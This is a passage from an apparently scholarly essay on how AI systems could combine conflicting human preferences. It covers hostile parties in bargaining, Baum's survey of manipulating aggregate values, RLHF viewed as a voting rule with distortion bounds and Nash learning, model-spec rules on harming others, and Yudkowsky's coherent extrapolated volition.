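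Changing the baseline doesn't make agreement any easier if everyone still has to consent. If one person wants exactly the opposite of what someone else in the group wants, no proposal can make both of them better off, so the whole group stays at its baseline. That is much better than −0.01, but it could mean that nobody gets a cure that all but one of them wanted. To avoid this, the group must either ignore some of that person's wishes or agree without him.

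### A veto over what others do to you

Under Cederborg's proposed rule, a preference about Steve, who stands for any ordinary person, counts only if it shows concern for Steve's wellbeing or if Steve would approve of counting it. Everyone gets the same protection. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve doesn't count, so their delegates can no longer use it as leverage in bargaining. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether the fanatics are bad people, and it still counts what they want for their own lives.

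The rule's drawbacks depend on how we decide which preferences are about Steve. If Steve has committed a murder, he won't approve of counting his neighbours' wish to punish him. Their wish to be safe still counts because it is about themselves, so the rule seems to allow prison as protection but not as retribution. Some people would welcome this, but others would say it leaves out justice. A fanatic could also exploit the distinction by saying he only wants to live in a town without heretics. Or he might sincerely believe that torment purifies the soul, so that his wish to torment Steve arguably shows concern for Steve's wellbeing. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the terms would rule out his scenario, but the AI would need to interpret them that way.

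The rule also gives up some deals that everyone would prefer, as in Sen's example of Lewd and Prude.

Cederborg concludes more broadly that launching an AI that does what a group wants would be extremely risky for an individual. With billions of people in the group, Steve has almost no influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts. This is true, but having little influence doesn't necessarily put him in great danger. A citizen of a large democracy has little influence over the laws that apply to her, and her safety depends on what her fellow citizens want and what rights she has. The argument does give Steve a good reason to insist on such rights before anyone builds the system.

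### Should hostile people count for nothing?

Adding up utilities needs no baseline, so nobody can exploit one. In the group with one hostile person out of a hundred, a good future is worth a total of 99 to the others, and the future he wants is worth −9,900 to them. His future would have the higher total only if he gained more than 9,999 from it. This method works only if we can compare his satisfaction with other people's suffering. Newberry and Ord designed their parliament partly to avoid such comparisons between moral theories.

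Someone who wanted more protection could give hostile people a weight of zero, or even a negative weight, which Harsanyi's original assumptions permit. Suppose a hostile person wants exactly the opposite of what would raise everyone else's total. Society then agrees with whichever side has more weight, as it did when Ana and Ben were exact opposites. If the others' total has a weight of 1, giving him a negative weight leads to the same choices as giving him zero, and so does giving him a small positive weight.

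The weight matters if he also wants ordinary things. With a weight of zero, society has no reason to treat his toothache unless somebody else cares about it. With a negative weight, society has a reason to cause him one, which makes the planner hostile too. Harsanyi's filter avoids both results because it ignores only his malicious preferences. It would also remove the fanatics' bargaining power if the AI applied it when working out the baseline, not only when judging the final deal.

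The ninety-nine could instead form a coalition without the hostile person. They wouldn't have to punish him, but he couldn't block their plans. But fifty-one people could exclude the other forty-nine in the same way. A coalition therefore needs a rule about whom it may exclude, and the people it excludes will not have agreed to the rule.

Arbital describes one such rule. The AI first works out what everyone would want after reflection. It then works out what the project's contributors would want, and they get a single yes-or-no vote on the result. If they vote no, the AI starts again, leaving out the parts of people's reasoning that would lead them to act without any concern for others if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote once more, and if they still say no, the AI shuts down. According to the page, anyone who objects to being left out has a weak case, because someone who thinks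 it is fine to act unilaterally can't complain when others do the same.

That answers the objection of someone who really would have ignored everyone else, but not of someone the system has misjudged. The contributors also get a power that nobody else has. In the page's example, 90 per cent of humanity fails the test, which leaves a minority in charge of the future. This prevents a disaster if the minority is right about the other 90 per cent, but if it is wrong, it has captured the compromise.

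A commenter on the Arbital page asks whether equal votes would prevent conflict, since they take influence away from powerful people such as researchers, investors and regulators. If the aim is to avoid a fight, it might be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. But this would give a hostile person with a powerful weapon more influence than a peaceful person without one.

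### Who decides that someone is hostile?

A fanatic will say that the heretics are the hostile ones, because in his view they lead others to damnation. People who think animals matter a great deal may see meat-eaters as supporting suffering on an enormous scale. If calling people hostile is enough to remove their votes, everyone has a reason to call their opponents hostile.

A useful test is whether someone wants the harm for its own sake. A meat-eater who would be just as happy with an identical steak grown in a factory doesn't want the animal to suffer, but the fanatic would not be satisfied if the heretics only seemed to be in pain. However, many ordinary people think that a murderer should suffer because he deserves it, and not only to protect others. A system that excluded every hostile party would exclude them too.

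Designers, contributors, courts or the AI itself could apply the test, and each could make mistakes or have an interest in the result. Nobody can check an AI's prediction of what someone would do with unlimited power. Mistakes matter less if the test removes a particular wish than if it removes a person's whole say. They also matter less if the baseline already stops people from harming each other, because a fanatic admitted by mistake can then do much less harm to the others. This is a good reason to set the baseline and protect people's control over their own lives first, and to exclude people only as a last resort.

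### Changing the people who count

The fanatics get their way with the wishes they already have, but a group can also capture the result by changing what other people want or whether those people count. Baum (2024) surveys ways of doing this in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. He defines manipulation as any action that changes the aggregate so that the result suits the person acting. The action can target who counts, how the system measures their values, or how it combines them.

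| Target | When people design the system | When the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Include only allies | Kill rivals or keep them from voting |
| How to measure values | Ask loaded questions | Spread disinformation or force rivals to assimilate |
| How to combine values | Draw groups to favour one side, as in gerrymandering | (Baum treats this as a change of design) |

A small change in who votes can let a minority win. If sixty people want a dam and forty want the valley left wild, the forty win if twenty-one of the sixty miss the vote. Baum lists real tactics of this kind, such as violence against Black voters in the United States, telling rivals the wrong polling day, and refusing employees time off to vote. Governments have also used forced sterilisation to shrink some groups. If AI systems ever count as members of society, someone could win a vote by copying software.

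Outsiders could hack the system, deceive its designers, or feed it inputs that make its algorithms err. Individuals can also misreport their values, as tactical voters do.

The designers themselves can get the answer they want without doing anything that looks improper, because several ways of deciding who counts are ethically defensible. They can pick the one that produces that answer and defend it on principle. Baum compares this to authoritarian governments that hold sham elections to look legitimate.

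Baum's most alarming example involves two countries. The first spends its money on AI and builds a system that will follow the values of everyone alive. The second spends its money on weapons and kills the population of the first, so the AI then follows the values of the survivors. Baum thinks a country might even risk nuclear war to achieve this, and might misjudge how much it would suffer itself.

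Arbital's version of the proposal is open to the same attack because it counts only the living. The page's justification is that the dead can't protest and the living can choose to include them. But if a government has killed its opponents, its supporters will make that choice. Designers could partly prevent this by fixing the list of people at an early date and still counting anyone who dies later, but this wouldn't correct for earlier killings. Baum argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, the world's combined values might give more weight to nonhuman animals and future generations.

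Yudkowsky's proposal is better protected against propaganda because it relies on what people would want if they knew more. Baum concedes that such systems may avoid manipulation of people's current values, but he expects them to be open to other kinds of manipulation.

Baum's evidence comes almost entirely from human politics. In 2024, he found few AI systems that combined many people's values, and most were for research, so people had little to gain by manipulating them. His examples show that people manipulate collective decisions when the stakes are high, but not how often they would manipulate an AI or which methods would work.

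### Defences against manipulation

Baum defines manipulation so broadly that it includes teaching ethics and campaigning for women's right to vote, so a designer can't simply forbid it. He suggests three tests for telling good manipulation from bad: whether an existing social choice process, such as democratic lawmaking, supports or forbids it; whether it makes the process include and measure people better; and whether it is right according to some independent moral theory. Killing opponents passes the second test if only living people count. In a dictatorship whose laws don't come from its citizens, it may pass the first as well, so only the third test would rule it out. The standard for judging manipulation therefore can't come from the combined values, since manipulation may already have changed them. Asking everyone to vote on who is hostile would be circular in the same way.

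Baum considers five responses. He rejects doing nothing. He thinks another response, setting a standard for good and bad manipulation, is necessary for the rest. Governments and companies could then act on that standard through law enforcement, security, public debate and diplomacy. He recommends watching how the technology develops and adapting these measures to the systems people build.

Designers could also give up combining people's values and have the AI aim at something else, such as total happiness. Killing people for their opinions would then no longer change the AI's goal, although someone could still tamper with the design or alter how much happiness people can feel.

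His last option is a hybrid, in which the AI mainly maximises total wellbeing and follows people's combined values where this doesn't reduce wellbeing much. This would also block the deal between the fanatics and the heretics, because even the lesser punishment would cause far more suffering than the fanatics' satisfaction could offset. But the designers would have to decide how to measure wellbeing and how large a loss to allow, and anyone who wanted to bias the system could start by influencing the designers.

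## What happens when AI systems are trained on conflicting judgments?

Few developers set out to build a system that combines many people's values, but anyone who trains a chatbot on human judgments does so anyway. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. Annotators read a prompt and two replies from a model, and pick the reply they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every reply a score, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices as well as possible.
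3. Developers train the language model towards replies with high scores, but penalise it for drifting too far from the way it answered before.

The second step usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If replies X and Y have scores $r_X$ and $r_Y$, the formula predicts that annotators will prefer X with probability

$$P(X \succ Y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_X-r_Y)}}.$$

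Suppose a user asks what to do about a quarrel with his father. Reply X urges him to make peace, and reply Y urges him to keep away. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer X, the fitted gap between the two replies' scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.405$. The gap would be the same if all the annotators thought X slightly better but found the replies so similar that four in ten chose Y by mistake.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. This has worked well for tasks on which people mostly agree. When they don't, fitting the scores also determines whose view prevails.

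How completely it prevails depends on the third step. A model that only maximises its score will always give X. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best it can do is to give each reply with probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(\text{reply})\,e^{r/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability before this training. The table shows how often it then gives X.

| Penalty strength | Model gave X half the time before | Model gave X a tenth of the time before |
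|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

An even-handed model trained with a penalty strength of 1 reproduces the annotators' split. At 0.1, it almost never reflects the judgments of the 40 per cent, even though those judgments haven't changed. The penalty therefore determines how much influence the minority has, though developers usually think of it as a way to keep training stable.

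Some of the minority's influence may disappear even earlier. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects record only the majority's verdict on each pair of replies before they fit the scores, so a split of 51 to 49 looks the same as one of 99 to 1.

### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose the annotators are typical of the users. Getting X instead of Y raises utility by 1 for 60 users in every 100 and lowers it by 5 for the other 40, whose fathers are violent. Giving everyone X instead of Y therefore changes total utility by $60-200=-140$, so adding up utilities favours Y. But if all the annotators pick the reply they prefer, 60 per cent pick X, and the comparisons would be the same if the other 40 per cent hardly cared.

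Inconsistent annotators reveal more. Someone who slightly prefers X will sometimes pick Y, whereas someone with a violent father will hardly ever pick X. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that people behave this way. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1, and suppose that each person prefers X with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u_X-u_Y)}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably choices follow utilities. On this scale, the stakes in the example are 0.2 and 1. If $\beta=5$, the larger group picks X only 73 per cent of the time and the smaller group almost never does. X wins 44 per cent of comparisons overall, so Y gets the higher score. But if $\beta=10$, the larger group picks X 88 per cent of the time, and X wins 53 per cent of comparisons. The reward model therefore finds the better reply when people are fairly unreliable, and misses it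 once $\beta$ exceeds about 8.

Developers could ask the same person the same question many times and see how often her answer changes, but in practice they may have only one comparison from each person. Halpern and colleagues note that such data can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that splits evenly between strong opposing views. A designer who wanted to maximise the product of people's utilities instead of their sum would need to tell these two populations apart.

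Developers can learn more by asking annotators somewhat richer questions. In certain mathematical models, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population, and asking people to choose the best of three replies is nearly enough. The time someone takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. These results depend on assumptions about how people's preferences vary, so they show what developers could learn in principle.

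### A voting rule that nobody chose

With enough data and a separate score for every reply, the fitted scores rank replies exactly as a version of the Borda count would. In this version, a reply's Borda score is the chance that it beats a competitor drawn at random from the replies that annotators compare. This is because the best fit makes each reply's predicted win rate equal to its actual win rate, and a reply with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate. The underlying equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments in the 1920s.

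Borda's method can give odd results when some replies are nearly the same. Suppose the model also produces Z, a clumsier paraphrase of Y that everyone likes a little less. The 60 per cent now rank them X, Y, Z, and the 40 per cent rank them Y, Z, X. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the results are as follows.

| Reply | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
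| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y now has the highest score, although 60 per cent of annotators still prefer X. The winner changed because someone added a bad copy of Y. This is a more serious problem for language models, which produce paraphrases all the time, than for elections, where candidates are seldom nearly identical.

Ariel Procaccia and others have proposed giving less weight to replies that have many close neighbours. This prevents the problem once developers have decided how to measure closeness, but that decision isn't always easy. For example, "make peace" and "make peace if you feel safe" use almost the same words, but a user with a violent father would not regard them as copies.

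The Borda count tends to favour replies that few people rank near the bottom, which might suit people who want a compromise. Critics complain that this also rewards bland replies.

In practice, a reward model has to score replies that no annotator has seen, so it learns what good replies have in common. Luise Ge and others proved that a reward model which adds up weighted features of a reply can rank reply Y above reply X even when every annotator prefers X. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and the best overall fit may get the comparison on which everyone agrees wrong. Following that ranking would mean passing up a Pareto improvement that even a crude voting rule would have accepted. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

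### How much welfare can training lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could give users to the average utility the trained model gives them. A distortion of 2 means users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

They prove that some loss is unavoidable. If each person provides one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

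$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

however many people take part. For large $\beta$ this is about $\beta/2$.

The proof uses a minority with a strong preference. Suppose $\beta=10$ and about 32 per cent of people value one reply, A, at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 68 per cent value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. Because the majority cares little, it often picks A by mistake, and each reply wins half of its comparisons. A's average utility is 0.32, and every other reply's is 0.07. But the comparisons don't distinguish A from the other replies, so a method could find it only by luck.

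RLHF does worse than this minimum. If developers apply no penalty for drifting, its distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it is at most the square of the minimum.

| $\beta$ | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When RLHF limits how far the model can drift from its starting point, its distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Suppose $\beta=10$ and there are three replies, A, B and C. One user in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Everybody else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Suppose also that C appears in nearly all the comparisons and nearly always wins. B beats C about 2.5 times in 10,000, because a few users prefer it, and A beats C about 2.2 times in 10,000, so B gets a higher score than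 A. If the model hardly ever produced C before training, the limit prevents it from switching to C. Training then moves it from A to B, which lowers users' average utility by a factor of 500.

This example is rather contrived. For B to come out ahead, C must appear in comparisons over 20,000 times as often as A or B, though many near-copies of C would have the same effect. Annotators must also see mostly replies that the model rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the same model that developers then train. Their bounds describe worst cases and don't measure how much welfare any existing chatbot loses.

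A ratio of utilities also depends on where zero is set. If A is worth 0.1 to Ana and B is worth nothing, A looks infinitely better for her. If they are worth 1 and 0.9, A looks only 11 per cent better, although the difference is still 0.1. The results also assume that we can compare one person's utilities with another's, which Arrow would have rejected. They are still useful for comparing methods, since the same assumptions apply to all of them.

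The same problem affects rankings of AI models. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare replies from two anonymous models, and the site uses Bradley and Terry's formula to turn their choices into scores. The top-ranked model may therefore be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues worry in particular that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the ranking can depend heavily on which models are compared with each other.

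### Letting two models compete

One remedy is to compare replies instead of scoring each one. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and others proposed in 2024, two candidate models answer the same prompt. Each model's payoff is the share of people who prefer its reply minus the share who prefer the other's, so the game is zero-sum.

Developers look for a strategy that no other strategy can beat on average. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, though it may involve choosing at random among several replies. Voting theorists already knew this solution as a maximal lottery, and Peter Fishburn worked out its properties in the 1980s.

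The method is most useful for majority cycles, such as the earlier one over the valley, in which each option loses to one of the others by two to one. Suppose a chatbot has to recommend one of the three. If it always recommends the dam, a rival can recommend farms and win two thirds of the time. If it recommends each a third of the time, any option a rival picks beats one of its recommendations, loses to another and ties with the third, so no rival can beat it on average.

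A reward model would give the three options equal scores, and training would leave the chatbot recommending each as often as before. The methods differ more when the majorities are unequal, for example when 60 per cent prefer the dam to the wild valley, 60 per cent prefer the wild valley to farms, and 80 per cent prefer farms to the dam.

| Option | Average share of votes in its two contests | Maximising the fitted score | Maximal lottery |
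|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 40% | Never | 20% |
| Wild valley | 50% | Never | 60% |
| Farms | 60% | Always | 20% |

Maximising the score always leads to farms, even though most people would rather leave the valley wild than farm it. The lottery gives the wild valley the best chance because it loses only to the dam, and only narrowly, while the dam loses heavily to farms.

Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning also achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, whichever replies annotators compare and however tightly developers limit the model's drift from its starting point. This holds as long as we compare the result with models that stay within the same limit. Adding exact copies of a reply doesn't affect Nash learning's lottery over replies, though Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can.

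But Nash learning does not help the users with violent fathers. If 60 per cent prefer X to Y, X beats every rival, so without a penalty the winning model always gives X. Adding the paraphrase Z makes no difference, because X beats that too. The 40 per cent would have been better off under the Borda count, which happened to give them Y. Nash learning compares how many people prefer each reply, so it has no more information than RLHF about how much they care.

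A lottery may also be an odd way to give advice, since someone who asks twice about the valley could get opposite recommendations. Such variation seems reasonable if the chatbot is choosing a style or a story, where it does little harm. It is harder to defend when people act on the answer together, because they must either build the dam or not.

The technique has improved since 2024. Cai and colleagues describe a move from training a model against a fixed opponent, which gives no protection against stronger opponents, to training it against versions of itself. For some of these methods, theorists could prove only that the average of all the models produced during training approaches the solution. For newer methods, they have proved that the final model does, which matters because companies normally release the final model. Cai and colleagues call a solution aligned in the sense that it wins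 at least half the time against any alternative, but a model could meet this standard and still be very bad for 40 per cent of its users.

### Can people gain by exaggerating?

All these methods work less well if annotators misreport what they want. Asking people how strongly they feel would help the 40 per cent only if everybody answered honestly. On a scale from 0 to 10, each side has a reason to say 10, and then the larger side wins again. A single vote between two replies avoids this problem, because nobody gains by voting for the reply they like less.

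When scores depend on many comparisons, people can gain by lying about their preferences. In the example with the clumsy paraphrase, X lost because everyone preferred Y to Z. If the 60 per cent who want X claim to prefer Z to Y, Y's average falls from 70 to 40 per cent, Z's rises to 50 per cent, and X wins with 60 per cent.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a different way of combining judgments. Ritesh Noothigattu and others proposed it in 2018, using the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. Their method describes each participant by a list of weights, such as how much the number of survivors matters to that person, and averages the lists. The car would then follow the average.

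Feffer and colleagues imagine two groups, where the members of each group all agree with each other, and count how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. If wins were proportional to group size, a minority of 40 per cent would win 40 per cent of these disputes. Their model implies the following results when everyone is honest.

| Cases in which the groups disagree | Minority of 20% wins | Minority of 40% wins |
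|---|---|---|
| Half | 16% of disputes | 37% of disputes |
| Five in six | 6% of disputes | 26% of disputes |
| All | None | None |

The minority gets less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups become more opposed. In the last row, each group's weights are the negative of the other's, so the average reflects only the majority's preferences. Harsanyi's weighted sum likewise reflects only one person's preferences when two people want exact opposites.

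Exaggeration makes things worse for the minority. Suppose 60 per cent of people care only about the number of survivors, and 40 per cent care only about whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Each person's report has the same overall strength, so people can misstate only the balance between the two considerations. If the majority pretends to prefer saving people who crossed illegally, reporting weights of −0.67 on legality and 0.75 on survivors, the average gives legality no weight and the car does exactly what the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always respond like this, and that it wins every dispute whenever the two groups' reports are stable, meaning that neither group would gain by changing its own. When the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, no pair of reports is stable, so the groups keep having reasons to change them.

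They argue informally that the members needn't conspire, because each person only has to know the sizes of the groups and which way the average points. People answering a survey about cars probably don't know this, and paid annotators may not care enough to lie. The result seems more relevant to organised groups that know their answers will set the rules for something important.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes an individual's reason to lie, but then the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and following her weights also removes the reason to lie, and on average the minority wins in exact proportion to its size. But Feffer and colleagues note that critics have long thought this leaves too much to chance in major decisions. The draw could also be dangerous if a hostile party is among those who might be picked.

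More recent work applies the same question to language models. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no annotator can get a model she likes better by misreporting, whatever the others report. It also considers a weaker standard, under which she can gain only a little by misreporting. The definition covers an annotator who pretends throughout to have different preferences, but not one who looks at the replies she has to compare before deciding which answers to flip. Cai and colleagues list other recent studies of truthful reporting and of how much weight each party should get. They conclude that training on conflicting preferences is partly an incentive-design problem.

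### Counting judgments and weighing reasons

Even if developers could solve all these problems and measure exactly what people think, they would still have to decide what to use those measurements for. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish social aggregation, which combines the judgments of different people, from moral aggregation, which weighs the considerations that bear on a decision.

One example is a system that decides whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The picture shows a naked child, who is still alive today, and it is also an important historical document. Somebody has to choose how the system compares the two options. If it counts the considerations in favour of each, it might find one for removing the post and two for keeping it. If it looks only at the most important consideration for each, it might find a serious objection to both.

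If 60 per cent of annotators want the post removed, we know how opinion divides, but we still have to decide whether the child's dignity outweighs the historical record. Some who voted to remove it may have been thinking of young users, and some who voted to keep it may have been thinking of newspaper readers. A reward model trained on these votes may apply the verdict to photographs where neither concern is relevant.

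Baum and Slavkovik want developers to stop treating consultation as morally neutral, not to stop consulting people. RLHF supports their point, because the strength of a penalty and the choice of which replies to compare can determine who wins. Many developers probably never thought of either as a moral question.

A defender of voting could answer that philosophers also disagree about how to weigh dignity against history, and that a vote at least gives people a say. This is a good reason to vote when everyone must live with the same result, but a weaker one when people can have different results. Baum and Slavkovik mention someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants her phone to block nude pictures. Letting a majority of other users decide what her phone shows would take away a choice she could make herself.

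The quarrel with the father is similar. If the chatbot asked the user whether his father was violent, it could give X to one person and Y to another, and nobody would lose. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to account for such differences. Developers can train separate reward models for different groups, show users several replies that reflect different views, or learn each user's preferences from a few choices. The last method could leave people hearing only what they already believe, so some researchers want to limit it. All three help most when a reply mainly affects the person who asked for it.

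### When a user's wish harms someone else

Personalising an assistant to Ben makes matters worse for Ana if he wants her to fail. Developers therefore also write rules about requests to harm others. In the February 2025 version of its rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) considered a user who asks for help harming another person. Being as helpful as possible would mean assisting him, but this conflicts with the aim of minimising harm.

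In the October 2025 version, OpenAI resolved such conflicts with a general rule and exceptions. The model should do what users and developers ask unless the request falls into specific categories, such as requests for advice that would help someone carry out a violent act. It should refuse those requests or give only a safe answer.

OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, published in March 2026, explains that every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. A safety rule outranks a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be made fun of generally outranks a default rule against abuse.

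These rules don't add up people's gains and losses. They let Ana's assistant help her apply for the flat even if Ben needs it much more, and they require it to refuse to help with a bomb however much the user would gain. This resembles Nozick's view of rights. The assistant doesn't have to compare Ana's utility with Ben's, which it could hardly do after hearing only one side, and users have less reason to exaggerate how much they want something.

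However, Ben can't give instructions in Ana's conversation, so only OpenAI's rules or the model's own judgment can protect his interests there. A user can reasonably waive a rule against making fun of him, but he can't waive it on behalf of a colleague. If Ben wants jokes about Ana to send round the office, the relevant consent is Ana's, and nobody has asked her for it.

Exceptions for severe harm also leave many ordinary conflicts unresolved. Slipping an error into Ana's presentation isn't violent, and neither is writing a misleading review of her café. The rule about violence doesn't cover either, though a model could refuse both on other grounds.

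OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update covered, among other things, how models should treat teenagers and handle false premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports a larger revision on 29 October 2026, which organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. It also adds guidance on side effects and on using judgment in unfamiliar situations, which could help with cases that no category covers. But when Ben asks for help against Ana, faithfulness to his intent conflicts with minimising harm to her, and the model has to decide how much harm is too much.

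In a related approach, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model learns from written principles as well as from people's comparisons. Halpern and colleagues argue that such methods move the aggregation problem to the choice and application of principles. People disagree about which principles to include, and somebody has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

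## Can an AI avoid aggregating preferences altogether?

Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, each want to outrank the other, and Ana is currently ahead. A rule against sabotage lets Ben's assistant protect Ana without anyone working out whether he would gain more than she would lose. An AI might be able to avoid such comparisons everywhere by acting only where people's wishes agree, giving each person a separate world, or following norms that people can accept for the job it does. Ana and Ben are a good test of these proposals because Goetz thought no AI could satisfy people with such wishes.

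### Acting only where wishes agree

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision, but giving him box B would respect what Yudkowsky calls his volition.

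To find someone's volition, an AI would model how their mind would change if they knew more, thought for longer, and became more like the person they wish they were. It would also model how people would influence one another along the way, since nobody's values develop in isolation.

The wish to be a better person can remove some conflicts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. The AI looks into his mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he would be horrified by his decision once the hatred faded, Yudkowsky would say that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

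Such predictions can be shaky, so Yudkowsky suggested some measures of how far to trust them, which he called ad hoc.

| Measure | What it describes | How it might apply to Ben's wish to outrank Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | There is an even chance that he would stop caring about rank |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | He resents being junior, but would hate the senior job if he got it |
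| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to his present self | Only years of experience would show him why he had stopped caring |

At a short distance, Ben would agree as soon as someone explained his volition to him. At a medium distance, he would need a lot of education and argument first. At a long distance, he would find his volition incomprehensible.

The AI would act where many people's volitions cohere, meaning they agree strongly and nobody strongly disagrees. Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a slight and muddled one held by 60 per cent.

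This example shows that CEV does combine conflicting preferences. If the AI added up the strength of each person's preference, the 10 per cent would prevail whenever each of them cared more than six times as much as each of the 60 per cent. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but any rule that lets strength of preference offset the number of people requires comparing how strongly different people feel. Requiring everyone to agree would avoid the comparison, but would also let a single objector block anything.

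Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. This caution seems sensible, because wrongly preventing something usually leaves more options open than wrongly bringing it about.

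Yudkowsky's test is how narrow a range of futures the AI would rule out or steer towards. It is harder to apply when both sides say they are preventing something, as when conservationists want to prevent a dam and its supporters want to prevent power cuts. Forbidding one dam in one valley rules out only a narrow range of futures, so the test seems to favour the conservationists. But the dam's supporters could reply that the conservationists are also steering towards a narrow outcome, in which the valley stays exactly as it is.

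Before he finished the paper, Yudkowsky came to see CEV mainly as a way of asking people what system they would want, which might not be CEV. If replacing the first system required nearly everyone's agreement, humanity could be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He therefore stopped treating the rules about coherence as a fixed part of the design and began treating them as something people might choose to keep.

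This makes the system easier to correct but gives minorities less protection. One questioner worried that a majority's extrapolated wishes could override a right he considered inalienable. Yudkowsky accepted that they could, but thought programmers who wrote their own list of rights into the system would be taking over the world. He would let a person he called the Last Judge look at the outcome and switch the system off, but not edit the outcome.

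### What happens where wishes don't agree?

Yudkowsky argued that if people's volitions never cohered, an AI implementing CEV shouldn't force them to. If the AI found that humanity doesn't want anything in particular, the project should fail visibly and safely. The programmers could try a few other reasonable definitions of "want", but they shouldn't keep searching until they found an answer they liked.

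He had some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes depend on factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses people would rather not have. He also argued that hatred tends to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Two groups that hate each other want opposite outcomes, but Gandhi's love for everyone supports the same outcomes as Martin Luther King's. This is true of general goodwill, but less so of love for particular people, since two devoted parents can each want the same school place for their own child.

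Arbital considers the more likely case, where people agree on only some things. Nearly everyone would want not to be killed by a runaway AI, but people would still like different pizza toppings. CEV should then prevent the killing and not interfere with the choice of toppings. If two people want different juices and a helper can bring only one, Arbital suggests finding a juice they both like or, failing that, tossing a coin. This is sensible, but it is still a way of aggregating preferences, since it chooses an option both people like if there is one and otherwise gives them an equal chance.

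Extrapolation might show that Ben doesn't really want to outrank Ana, or that he wishes he didn't. But if both still want the higher rank after extrapolation, their wishes conflict and the AI leaves the ranking alone. It can still improve their health and raise their salaries, but Ana stays ahead, even if she got her position only because the manager is her uncle.

The main objection to acting only on agreement is that it favours whoever is ahead when the AI arrives. If an AI could easily reverse the ranking and doesn't, Ana has benefited from its restraint. Tossing a coin wouldn't clearly be better, because it would ignore whether she had earned her position. A commenter on the Arbital page raises the same difficulty with the example of someone who suddenly becomes dictator of the world and wants to treat people decently. The dictator could share out all resources equally or leave everything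 as it was, and people would justifiably object to either choice.

A defender could reply that Ana and Ben remain free to compete. That is a fair answer if the company's process for choosing leaders works tolerably well. The objection also applies less to extreme inequalities. If millions of people strongly want a dictator gone, his wish to stay would hardly cancel theirs. People on the losing side of a fairly even dispute have the most reason to complain.

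CEV does more about malice than about the other three kinds of conflict. The man who wants his neighbour's business to fail might give up that wish on reflection, and if he didn't, she would have a strong and settled objection to it. This protection can fail if the delegates bargain under a lottery, as Cederborg's fanatics show. An AI following CEV could also build more flats, since few people would object, but it would have no agreed answer to who gets the last one by the river. It would leave Ana's and Ben's ranks unchanged. It would probably leave the valley to ordinary politics, unless one side felt much more strongly than the other.

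### A universe for each person

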